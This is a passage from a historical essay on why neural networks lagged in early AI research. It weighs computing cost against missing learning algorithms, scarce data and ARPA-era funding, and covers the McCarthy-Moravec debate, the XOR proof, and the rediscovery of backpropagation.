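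John McCarthy replied within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), and used these numbers to argue against Moravec. If the eye takes in ten images a second, 10,000 operations a second is 1,000 per image. A PDP-10 could do that in 160,000 seconds (just under two days), and the new KL10 processor in about nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and argued that if brute force could solve vision, he should be able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

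This is a good objection to the idea that slow machines made success impossible, but a much weaker one to the idea that they slowed progress. Somebody first had to find out which 1,000 operations to perform, and McCarthy himself said it was "simply false" that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known. At nine hours per image, a computer running nonstop would process about 1,000 images a year. That is plenty for demonstrating a finished method, but not for developing one by trial and error, and a program that learned from examples would need to process the same images many times. Moravec had similarly argued that with more computing power, researchers could compare rival schemes by experiment instead of arguing about them.

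McCarthy's comments confirm Moravec's later account that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, but he also allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase Moravec was asking for. He thus accepted that more computing power could help, though it might be neither necessary nor enough.

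### When does a learner become cheaper than a rule base?

Both Moravec's complaint and Douglas's remark about human effort suggest that people and machines are substitutes. A project can reach a given level of performance by paying people to write down knowledge, or by paying for the computation that extracts it from examples. Suppose that a rule base takes H person-years at w dollars each, and that a learning program needs N operations at p dollars each to do the task equally well. The learner is cheaper when

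p × N < w × H, or equivalently p < wH / N

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The rule base takes 10 person-years at $100,000 each, or $1 million in total. The learner needs 10¹⁵ operations, so the two cost the same when an operation costs $1,000,000 / 10¹⁵ = 10⁻⁹ dollars. If the price starts 100 times higher, the learner costs $100 million, and hardly any sponsor would consider it. If the price then halves every two years, it reaches break-even after log₂100 ≈ 6.6 halvings, or about 13 years. If the price never falls, writing rules remains cheaper.

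The prices in this example are realistic for the period. Suppose a laboratory ran each machine continuously for five years and paid only for the hardware. At Dongarra's speeds, an operation would have cost about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ dollars on a PDP-10 of 1967, 10⁻⁸ on a VAX at its 1982 price, and 8 × 10⁻¹² on the Gateway PC of 1993. The price would have fallen below 10⁻⁹ dollars in the later 1980s, about when connectionism revived. That match is not evidence, because a different guess for N would move the date by years.

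The formula can also account for the other explanations. A learning method that needed a hundredth of the operations would break even on the first day without cheaper hardware, so the lack of a better method can be mistaken for the high price of computing. If collecting the examples costs D dollars, the condition becomes p < (wH − D) / N. With D at $900,000, the price has to fall to 10⁻¹⁰ and the wait grows from 13 years to 20. With D above $1 million, the rule base is cheaper even if computing is free. By contrast, if maintaining the rules doubles their total cost and the learner needs no comparable upkeep, break-even comes two years sooner.

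The model assumes that a project can buy as many operations as it likes at the going price. That is badly wrong for this period, so compute per project matters separately from price-performance. A VAX would have needed about 226 years to perform 10¹⁵ operations. The Gateway could do them for about $8,000 worth of machine time, far below the cost of the rule base, but it would take 13 years. A project with one machine therefore had to wait until long after the computation became affordable, or borrow machines from colleagues. Moravec borrowed them, running learning programs for weeks over the holidays on a few dozen computers at once.

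The price of an operation also depends on the type of operation. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that neural networks were held back for decades largely because the available hardware was the wrong type. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a single channel, which makes them poorly suited to multiplying large arrays of numbers. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. So p could have stayed high for the operations a network needs while computing in general became cheap. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

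### If people and machines are complements

A method may also need both computing and human work, with neither able to replace the other. Suppose that the learner in the example takes 10¹⁵ operations and also needs 10 person-years of work by researchers to design and adjust it. It costs $101 million at the start and $2 million after 13 years. However cheap computing becomes, the learner never costs less than $1 million, so it can never undercut the rule base. It has to win by doing the task better, and cheaper computers make that more affordable to attempt.

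Economists express the difference with an elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the research effort F that a laboratory gets from computing power K and labour L:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ sets the weight of computing. Computing and staff are substitutes if σ is above 1, so enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if σ is below 1, so the scarcer one holds back the whole project. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 from how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. When they counted all research computing, they got 2.58, which means strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its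 largest models, they got roughly zero, which means perfect complements. They had only 27 observations, and had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Since σ is this uncertain for recent companies, nobody is likely to measure it for the laboratories of the 1970s.

Computing in this period may have been a substitute for some kinds of work and a complement to others. A knowledge engineer did by hand what a learning program would otherwise have done, and so was a substitute for computing. A researcher trying to invent a learning method had to run experiments, so computing complemented that work. Expensive computing would then have hurt connectionism in two ways, by making rules cheaper than learning and by slowing the search for better learning methods. This strengthens the case that computing was the cause, but it also makes the case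 harder to test, because almost any missing idea can be blamed on slow machines.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use the case between the two, σ = 1, where the formula becomes

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

with A standing for productivity. They took the exponent 0.2 from the share of income in American research organisations that does not go to employees, and did not adjust it to fit the history of AI. The formula nevertheless follows the growth in AI papers and patents reasonably well over five decades, and the periods that people call AI winters do not stand out. A thousandfold increase in computing, with the same number of researchers, would multiply output by 1000^0.2, or about four. Papers and patents doubled roughly every ten years, so this is equivalent to some twenty years of growth. That would have been a very large gain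 for the AI of the 1970s, but papers on expert systems count towards it as much as papers on neural networks.

### Hanson's questions and Moravec's answers

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress was supposed to depend on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful one that any AI researcher could use. If it depended on the median, sponsors could have sped up progress by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the maximum, Moravec had to show that this had also stayed near 1 MIPS. Hanson believed that some researchers had used Connection Machines, which were much faster than that, before 1990.

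Moravec answered that almost nobody in AI had more computing power, except in areas such as computer chess, for which manufacturers lent their best machines. Only a handful of supercomputers existed, and most were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. He wrote that the "few millions" spent over the decades, even if pooled, would not have bought AI a serious one, let alone paid for its upkeep. This is hard to reconcile with the $10 million he gives elsewhere as the cost of a single AI machine of the mid-1960s.

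During a 1992 sabbatical at the company Thinking Machines, Moravec tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on its Connection Machine, a computer built from thousands of tiny processors linked in a grid. The program had to keep realigning two grids, the sensor readings and the map, and exchanging data between processors took so long that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. The Sparc-2 workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS, so two of those would have done as well for less money and with far less trouble. He reported that other users had the same experience. Several AI laboratories had received a version with 4,096 processors, the CM-2, and he said these machines stood mostly idle. The more flexible CM-5 cost a few million dollars even in its smallest version.

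The trial is a reason not to assume that researchers could use all of a supercomputer's advertised power. But it is limited evidence about neural networks, because it took place after the 1 MIPS era and involved one program with an awkward pattern of communication, on a machine that Moravec called very good for calculations that fit a grid. Hooker says the Connection Machine's design favoured logic programming and suited neural networks badly. If so, the machine was a poor test of what connectionists could have done with plenty of computing power.

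Moravec considered the proposal to fire most researchers. He calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would have increased those sites' computing power 100-fold. This would have put them about seven years ahead at the pace of the 1990s, or 13 years ahead in the 1970s, when computers took two years to double in power. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that the surviving 1% would still have had ten times as much funding as before, so by Moravec's logic progress should have sped up.

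Moravec then conceded that in extreme cases "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", and a few days later he offered a simple model. A thousand researchers, each with a $100,000 salary and a $100,000 computer, wait 20 years for their machines to reach the power that human-level AI requires. If the sponsor keeps only 125 of them and gives each eight times the computing, the machines are ready in year 17. With ten researchers and a $10 million supercomputer each, they are ready in year 14. But Moravec now treated people and computers as complements. He did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by year 14, because many discoveries depend on luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

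Hanson said that the model still lacked a production function, a formula for how fast a given number of researchers with given machines would succeed. Douglas and Verstyuk's formula is one candidate. Under it, if a sponsor fired 99% of researchers and left total computing unchanged, output would fall to 0.01^0.8, or about 2.5%, of its previous level. If the formula is correct, Moravec was right to reject the proposal, but computing power alone does not determine the rate of progress, as he had held. The formula uses totals, so it cannot show whether some experiments need more computing power in one place than any ordinary project had.

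Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, where programs had improved along with the machines. Many AI researchers had long avoided those subjects because they seemed to depend on computing power, and had chosen ones that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Hanson also asked why faster machines should have helped with the subjects they chose. Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought, and that intelligence needs vast computing power as well as vast knowledge. Hanson asked again whether acquiring all that knowledge would keep pace with hardware, and Moravec gave no direct answer. In the same set of comments as Hanson's, Włodzisław Duch of Nicholas Copernicus University pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences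 per second its machines would perform and had produced little.

The question about problems damages Moravec's case more, because his examples come from the fields where computing power was most likely to matter. XCON fits Hanson's description of a knowledge-limited task well, since it needed only a few minutes of processor time per order but years of work on its rules. But if researchers avoided vision and speech because their machines were too slow, expensive computing had already shaped the field before anyone chose between rules and learning. This would have been a better answer than the one Moravec gave. It would explain why so many people worked on problems that suited rules, but not why those who worked on vision and speech used the methods they did.

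## The case that learning algorithms and data were missing

In 1970 nobody in vision or speech research knew how to train a network with several layers of adjustable weights, however fast the computer. This is the simplest argument against blaming the price of computing, and the shortage of training examples is another. Both problems were partly tied to hardware, since slow machines may have delayed the ideas and expensive storage may have kept collections of examples small.

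### What Minsky and Papert proved

The perceptrons in Minsky and Papert's book have a layer of fixed detectors, each receiving some of the points in a picture, and one output unit that computes a weighted sum of the detectors' signals. Training changes only the weights.

The best-known task that defeats a single unit is exclusive or (XOR), where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ gets all four cases right only if

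- for inputs (0, 0), 0 ≤ θ
- for inputs (1, 0), w₁ > θ
- for inputs (0, 1), w₂ > θ
- for inputs (1, 1), w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the condition for (1, 1). No weights satisfy all the conditions, so a faster computer could not find them.

XOR is the two-point case of parity, the question of whether a picture has an odd number of black points. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one detector receives every point in the picture. They also proved that to tell whether a figure is all in one piece, a perceptron needs larger detectors as the picture grows.

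Minsky and Papert had no such theorem about networks with more trainable layers. They offered only their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Hinton, in *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, remembers *Perceptrons* as strongly implying that neither deeper networks nor better learning algorithms would help. A university textbook chapter, *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, puts most of the blame on readers, arguing that the theorems were correct but the AI community took them to mean far more than they did.

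Two layers are enough for XOR. One unit in the first layer outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are. The output unit subtracts the second result from the first. Yuxi Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, argues that XOR cannot have ended research on neural networks, because researchers had known about such constructions for decades. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, and Minsky's own 1954 doctoral thesis contained many examples. But nobody knew how a program could find the weights of both layers from training examples.

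### Why step functions blocked training

The obvious approach is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts every weight to reduce it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford used it from about 1960 to train a single unit, the ADALINE. They measured the error on the weighted sum, before the unit turned the sum into a 0 or a 1.

That does not work for a unit in the middle of a network, because the unit affects the error only through its own output. Suppose its weighted sum is 0.4 and its threshold is 0.5. Raising a weight slightly may bring the sum to 0.41, but the output is still 0, so the error doesn't change. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps and no slope exists, so gradient descent cannot use it to determine how to change the weights.

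The remedy is a unit whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Hinton's *Connectionist Learning Procedures* gives the usual choice, the logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and describes it as a smoothed version of a step. Its slope is s(z)(1 − s(z)).

Take the smallest possible two-layer network, with one input x, one middle unit h and one output y:

h = s(wx), y = s(vh), error E = ½(y − t)²

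Here t is the correct answer. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the effects along the path from each weight to the error:

∂E/∂v = (y − t) × y(1 − y) × h

∂E/∂w = (y − t) × y(1 − y) × v × h(1 − h) × x

Suppose x = 1, t = 1, w = 0 and v = 1. Then h = 0.5 and y = 0.622, which is too low. The factor that both formulas share, (y − t) × y(1 − y), is −0.089. The slope for v is −0.089 × 0.5 = −0.044, and the slope for w is −0.089 × 1 × 0.25 = −0.022. Both are negative, so both weights should rise. If each rises by the size of its slope, v becomes 1.044, w becomes 0.022 and the output rises to 0.629. With a step function in the middle, the factor h(1 − h) would be zero, and w would never change.

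The program computes the shared factor once, at the output, and passes it back through the network, which gives backpropagation its name. A program could instead estimate the slopes by changing one weight at a time and measuring the error again, but Hinton says backpropagation is a million times more efficient for a network with a million weights.

The gain is smaller for smaller networks, but still large. In a network with 1,000 weights, testing the weights one at a time takes 1,000 runs per example. A forward and a backward pass together take about as much computation as three runs, so backpropagation is about 330 times as fast. At the 1970s rate of improvement, hardware took about 17 years to speed up that much.

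### Linnainmaa, Werbos and Rumelhart

People discovered the method several times before it caught on. Seppo Linnainmaa had a version running on a computer in 1970, according to the University of Waterloo's *A brief history of deep learning*. His version was part of a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki about how rounding errors build up in long calculations, which neural-network researchers had no reason to read.

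Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out backpropagation for neural networks in 1971 or 1972, as a mathematical version of Freud's theory of psychic energy. By his own later account, which Liu quotes, his thesis committee wanted theorems, and he looked for a supporter. Minsky turned him down, saying that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and that a model with smooth units would contradict the biologists. When Werbos returned with a simpler version, the committee replied that it would work but was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He lost his funding, finished the thesis in 1974, went to work for the federal government and did not publish the method more widely until 1982.

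None of these objections was about the cost of computing. The only recorded objection about hardware came many years later, when Minsky told the sociologist Mikel Olazaran that the computers of 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive" for backpropagation. In the same answer he said the real problem had been a lack of good ideas, and that the method converges slowly and can't learn anything difficult.

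David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in the early 1980s and explained it to Geoffrey Hinton, who resisted the idea for about three years. Hinton first argued that units starting with identical weights would receive identical corrections and so could never learn different things. Rumelhart proposed starting from random weights. Hinton then argued that the method would get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although much better settings exist. He preferred Boltzmann machines, networks that were more elegant but turned out not to work well in practice.

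When Hinton finally tried backpropagation, he trained a network with eight inputs, three middle units and eight outputs to reproduce its input. The weights looked wrong to him and he concluded that the method was no good, but when he checked the error, it was zero.

The 1986 *Nature* paper succeeded partly because it had a better demonstration. Hinton told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that he had turned two family trees into 112 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person. He trained a network on 104 of them to predict the second person. The network learned to represent each person by features such as nationality and generation, which nobody had programmed in. A referee later told him that this example had decided the matter. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, he says he had also lobbied a likely referee beforehand.

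In *Neural networks, 1900*, a lecture at Berkeley, Liu (2024) suggests that backpropagation took so long because of bad luck, the fear of local minima, the belief that artificial neurons must be binary because real ones are, and a habit of treating learning as the design of logic circuits. He adds that he doesn't know for sure. The belief in binary neurons has the best evidence, because it appears independently in Werbos's and Widrow's accounts. Widrow recalled that his group badly wanted something like backpropagation, but that their units all had sharp steps and nobody knew to replace them.

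### No way to scale

Liu's own explanation for the decline of connectionism is that its learning methods could not scale. Rosenblatt trained the output layer and mostly left the detectors random. This works if the random detectors happen to include the right ones, which becomes less likely as pictures get larger. The Mark I's 400-pixel camera has 79,800 pairs of pixels and more than ten million triples, so a machine with a few hundred random detectors covers almost none of the combinations that might matter.

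The alternative learning methods were fiddly. Widrow's MADALINE, a network built from ADALINEs, reached about 1,000 weights with a makeshift rule that trained its first layer, and the project went no further. Nils Nilsson remembered Charles Rosen, who led the group at the Stanford Research Institute, simulating one scheme after another by hand on squared paper, none of which worked.

On this account, the lack of an idea mattered more than the lack of computing power, and the hardware of the 1960s partly supports this. Rosenblatt's group could build much larger networks than it knew how to train. His last big machine, Tobermory, filled a room and stored 12,000 weights in magnetic cores. By the time he finished it in 1967, ordinary computers could simulate such a network faster than the machine could run it.

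Minsky cited cost when he explained why he had given up his early hopes for large random networks. He told The New Yorker in 1981 that either the networks were a bad idea or they would need thousands or millions of neurons, and he couldn't afford to build a machine like that. Even if he could have, it would probably have failed, because a random network without a good learning method has the same problem at any size.

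### What there was to learn from in 1980

By 1980 governments and companies had a great deal of machine-readable data, including censuses, payrolls, library catalogues and satellite pictures. Little of it was useful for training an AI program, because a learner needs examples paired with correct answers. Linguists had the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English from 1961, which was enough for counting words but tiny by later standards.

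Storage was one constraint. As a student at Edinburgh in about 1973, Hinton was one of 40 people sharing a computer with 192 kilobytes of memory. Its disk, which he remembers as huge, held two megabytes, enough for 30 pictures of 256 by 256 points at one byte per point.

Seagate's first disk drive for small computers came out in 1980, held five megabytes and cost about $1,500, or $300 a megabyte. Magnetic tape was far cheaper. A standard 2,400-foot reel at 1,600 characters per inch held up to 46 megabytes. The table estimates what some collections would have needed.

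| Collection | Size | Cost on disk at the 1980 price | Reels of tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus | about 6 MB | $1,800 | 1 |
| 10,000 pictures of 256 by 256 points | 655 MB | $197,000 | 15 |
| 14 million pictures of the same size | 918,000 MB | $275 million | 20,000 |

ImageNet, the collection on which neural networks convinced computer vision researchers in 2012, has fourteen million labelled images. Storing anything like it was not feasible in 1980, so at that scale the lack of data was largely a hardware problem. The Web, which later supplied the pictures and let ImageNet's creators recruit people all over the world to label them, also depended on cheap computers.

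A laboratory that could afford a PDP-10 could also have afforded to build a collection of 10,000 labelled pictures, if anyone had wanted one. The pictures would have fitted on 15 reels of tape. A tape drive has to read a reel from end to end, but a training program goes through its examples in order anyway. At ten seconds a picture, one person could have labelled the whole set in about 28 hours, although digitising the pictures would have taken longer.

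Hardly anyone collected large datasets. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, as saying that before it "people did not believe in data". A mentor warned her in 2007 that she was leaping too far ahead of her field, and colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the time would benefit from so many images. Storage was cheap by then, but researchers had little reason to collect examples until they had a method that could use them, so data were scarce partly because methods were missing. Speech was the main exception, as Hinton told Mitchell, because DARPA wanted large datasets for comparing rival systems.

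### Thousands or millions of times too slow

Backpropagation disappointed its inventors after 1986. It did well on some kinds of speech and handwriting, but by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had moved on to other methods. Hinton's later, much-quoted explanation of what went wrong exists in two versions.

In a lecture on the history of the method, Hinton said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. He added that the initial weights were typically too small, so the corrections died away before they reached the early layers. Skynet Today's *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning* attributes a different version to him without naming a talk. In that version, computers were "millions" of times too slow, labelled datasets were "thousands" of times too small, the initial weights were badly chosen, and the non-linearity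 (the function that turns a unit's sum into its output) was the wrong type. Gao's university course slides, *A brief history of deep learning*, repeat the list from the Skynet Today article, so they are not separate evidence of what he said.

The two versions may start from different dates. The lecture is about why researchers gave up on the method in the late 1990s, while the larger numbers fit the mid-1980s better. The two graphics cards that Hinton's students used for ImageNet in 2012 had a combined peak of roughly three million MFLOPS, nearly three million times the sustained speed of a Sun-4/260 workstation of about 1987, though peak speed overstates the cards' performance in practice. By Moravec's doubling times, computers became several hundred to several thousand times as powerful between 1986 and 1998. Dividing "millions" by that increase gives roughly "thousands".

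The formula for ∂E/∂w shows the two faults in the design of the networks. Every extra layer multiplies the correction by another weight and another slope, and the slope of the logistic function is never more than 0.25. With weights of about 1, ten such layers shrink the correction to less than a millionth of its size. Larger initial weights, scaled to suit each layer, help. The rectified linear unit, which outputs its sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, also helps because its slope is 1 whenever it is active. Around 2010, three groups found that this simple function worked best, though Kunihiko Fukushima had used units of this shape in a hand-designed vision network in 1969.

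Hinton has ranked the causes differently over time. In the abstract of *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, written when he still recommended training networks on unlabelled data first, he blames scarce labels and the difficulty of optimising the weights, and doesn't mention slow computers. In the Turing lecture he calls the increase in computing power "the deciding factor" and credits his own community with only a few technical advances. The later view gives most of the credit to other people, which counts in its favour, but it also implies that the method he had defended for decades was right all along.

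There is also some experimental evidence for it. In "Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010), Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues used plain backpropagation on graphics chips, with very large networks and many distorted copies of the training images. Skynet Today reports an error rate of 0.35% on a standard test, against 1.25% for Hinton's much more elaborate method of 2006. The researchers had the same labelled digits as everyone else and generated the extra examples by computer, so computing power substituted for both cleverer training and more collected data. However, the result provides no evidence about the years before backpropagation, and realistic copies of handwritten digits are easy to make.

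### Would cheap experiments have produced the ideas sooner?

Liu thinks that ideas generally follow computing power. He cites the residual network and the transformer, two network designs of the 2010s that their inventors found through months of trial and error on fast machines. Without such experiments, he writes, researchers can only wander through a vast space of possible ideas. He acknowledges his bias and includes a Latin motto meaning roughly that computation conquers all.

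This explanation fits rectified units and careful initialisation well. They correct faults that are mild in a network with one middle layer but severe in a network with ten, so researchers were unlikely to understand those faults before they could afford to train deep networks repeatedly.

The cost of computing does not explain the timing of backpropagation well. The network that changed Hinton's mind had 48 connections between its layers, while the Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s had more than ten times as many adjustable weights. The family trees needed a somewhat larger network. If that network had about 600 weights and went through its 104 examples 1,500 times, with six operations per weight for each example, training would have taken about 560 million operations. That is about 35 minutes on the PDP-10 processor of 1975, or four hours on the one from 1967. Any well-equipped AI laboratory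 could have run the demonstration more than a decade before *Nature* published it.

Cheaper computers might still have helped indirectly, if someone who had one had tried a smooth unit out of curiosity. In a lecture, Liu lists cheap minicomputers such as the PDP-11 among the causes of the revival in the 1980s. Rosen could have tested hundreds of schemes with his own computer instead of squared paper, although they might all have kept the step function. Small demonstrations also don't convince everyone. Hinton told Mitchell that "you couldn't convince anybody when computers were slow", because the method worked only on little problems and critics said that those were not real vision.

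Discovering backpropagation earlier might therefore have changed less than one would expect. Liu calls it the only case where the lack of a good idea really hurt, but asks what anyone could have made with it in the 1970s. He considers its absence a personal tragedy for Widrow and Rosenblatt but hardly one for the field. He thinks Ted Hoff, who had worked on the ADALINE with Widrow, was right to leave neural networks for Intel, where he helped develop the microprocessor.

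## The case that funding and institutions decided the outcome

Most of the groups that had failed to train layered networks gave up in the mid-1960s, though they could have gone on trying. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that their rivals already held the grants, computers and university posts, and that this decided how the field judged neural networks. Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, including Minsky, Widrow and two former officials of the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which had paid for Rosenblatt's work.

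### How the argument over perceptrons ended

Olazaran starts from the principle, taken from the sociology of science, that people can always interpret a result in more than one way, so in theory they could argue about it forever. In practice they stop when one side has so many supporters and resources that the other can no longer answer it. He calls this closure and dates the closure of the perceptron debate to between the mid-1960s and 1969.

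One of his examples is parity, the odd-or-even task from *Perceptrons*. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a simple program on an ordinary computer could do what their perceptron could not. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't do it either, since nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Block accepted the theorem but didn't think it mattered to anyone trying to imitate human perception. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the single-layer perceptron as the finished design, when its inventors saw it as a first step.

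Many people took Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as a verdict on neural networks of every kind. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, republished by The Daily Papert, Papert likened the standard history to a fairy tale about two sister sciences. But he conceded that AI researchers' preference for universal answers made this reading of the book almost inevitable. He also admitted that part of the motive for writing it was that "funding and research energy were being dissipated" on connectionist applications. Minsky told Olazaran much the same about rivals who wanted money for bigger machines.

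Olazaran holds that technical superiority can never explain why one side won, because superiority is what the two sides were arguing about. This stops a historian from assuming that the winners were right. But it also means that Olazaran could not have concluded that neural networks lost because they didn't work, even though much of what his interviewees told him was about networks that didn't work.

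### Widrow, Rosen and Rosenblatt

Widrow said his group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with two adjustable layers. Meanwhile, the group's rule for training a single unit was proving useful elsewhere. An antenna that used the rule learned to ignore signals from the direction of a jammer. Engineers at Bell Laboratories put adaptive filters into telephone equipment, where they cancelled echoes and, according to Widrow, let a line carry four times as much data. He described each filter as effectively a network with one neuron. By about 1966 he had moved to this work. He said he did so because he was frustrated with training layered networks and was succeeding with adaptive filters and antennas, and he did not mention losing a grant.

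Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on neural networks from 1960 to the start of 1966, mostly with Army money. The group built Minos, the largest network machine of its time, with 6,600 adjustable weights stored in magnetic cores. In an early test, Minos had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 categories. After 75 passes through the slides, it still got about five wrong per pass. The researchers tested it only on the slides used to train it, and new slides would have been harder.

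As the money ran out, Rosen's team spent three or four months looking for a new project and chose a mobile robot, later named Shakey. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught them Lisp. Rosen recalled that it still took up to two years to get money from ARPA (as DARPA was then called), because some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons. So a background in neural networks did count against a group, but Nils Nilsson, who led the theoretical work, said the team had already decided they had taken networks about as far as they could.

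Rosenblatt never gave up, but he couldn't pay for what he wanted to build. Marvin Denicoff of ONR said that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Neither ARPA nor the National Science Foundation would support Rosenblatt on that scale. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt was offering science with no large practical benefit, and was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out. A colleague at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that restricted the Pentagon to funding research with direct military relevance. He said Rosenblatt's grants had "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

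Marshall Yovits, who had managed ONR's support for Rosenblatt, gave a different reason. He said a large machine would have been pointless even with the money, because the electronics to build it did not exist yet. If ARPA's officials thought the same, they refused to fund Rosenblatt partly because the hardware was not ready, and the lack of funding resulted from expensive computing.

The dates also count against funding as the original cause. Widrow's and Rosen's groups were in trouble by 1965 or 1966, several years before *Perceptrons* and the Mansfield Amendment, and both had failed to train a second layer. Funding better explains why so few people replaced them. Paul Werbos, for example, could not find a sponsor for backpropagation in the early 1970s. If even one well-funded American group had still been working on layered networks, it might have recognised the value of his idea.

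### ARPA's chosen laboratories

According to James Fleck, whose study Olazaran draws on, ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. It preferred to concentrate its money in a few places, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. Fleck adds that the high cost of adequate computers "effectively barred other groups from competing".

Rosen's group was one of the outsiders. It built Minos from scratch partly because it had no computer to simulate a network on, and it got one only in June 1964, four years into the project. At Moravec's price of $1 million for a PDP-10, an ONR grant of $50,000 a year would have taken 20 years to pay for the machine, with nothing left for salaries. But outsiders could sometimes borrow a computer. In 1958 Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM 704. It learned to tell whether a square was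 on the left or the right, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials.

Bold promises don't explain why ARPA favoured the Carnegie group over Rosenblatt's project, because both made them. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) traces the agency's interest in AI to predictions by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, the leaders of the Carnegie group, who claimed in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The New York Times reported in 1958 that the Navy expected Rosenblatt's machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

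The favoured laboratories could lose funding too. Garvey quotes Moravec's recollection that in the early 1970s ARPA cut some contracts from $2 million a year to almost nothing because researchers had kept promising more and delivered too little. If Moravec is right, ARPA gave at least some weight to results.

In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council in 1973. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the central nervous system, and robotics. He thought automation would succeed only in close contact with engineering, and brain models only with psychology and neurobiology. He wanted robotics absorbed into the other two. Funding cuts followed, mainly in robotics, and American sponsors later cut robotics projects too, including Shakey. Lighthill had given research resembling neural networks as much attention as symbolic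 AI, so the best-known official attack on AI in the 1970s damaged symbolic AI more than it damaged that research.

### What students read

ARPA's laboratories also trained the people who wrote the textbooks. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had taken their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely used, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned neural networks, although he specialised in machine learning and vision. Elaine Rich gave them two sentences in her 1983 textbook, telling students that none of the many attempts to build a learning program from a random network had met with "any degree of success".

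Haigh writes that neural networks were "purged" from mainstream computer science. That word may be too strong for what some textbook authors did. Nilsson had written a book on training networks in 1965, while at SRI, so he knew what he was omitting when he left them out of his 1980 textbook, the first serious competitor to Winston's.

The effect on students was probably the same either way. Someone who learned AI from these books in 1980 would not have known that training a layered network was an open problem, or that it might be worth solving. An editorial judgement that was reasonable in 1966 became hard to revise because each new group of students knew less about the alternative than their teachers did.

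### The national programmes of the 1980s

Japan's Fifth Generation project was a ten-year government plan to develop new computers and AI software, especially for natural language and reasoning from stored knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum praised it in a keynote speech in Tokyo in 1981. According to Garvey, he then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat. In a 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck wrote that the United States could become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Garvey points out that the Japanese had not planned any commercial products. But the warning worked, and Feigenbaum later said the book had helped sell the Strategic Computing Initiative to Congress.

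Britain's Alvey programme and the European Community's ESPRIT soon followed. The budgets in the table come from Garvey, except for the higher Japanese figure and the budget of DARPA's later neural network programme, which come from Olazaran.

| Programme | Began | Budget | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1981 | $500 million or $850 million over ten years | $50 million to $85 million |
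| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years | $100 million |
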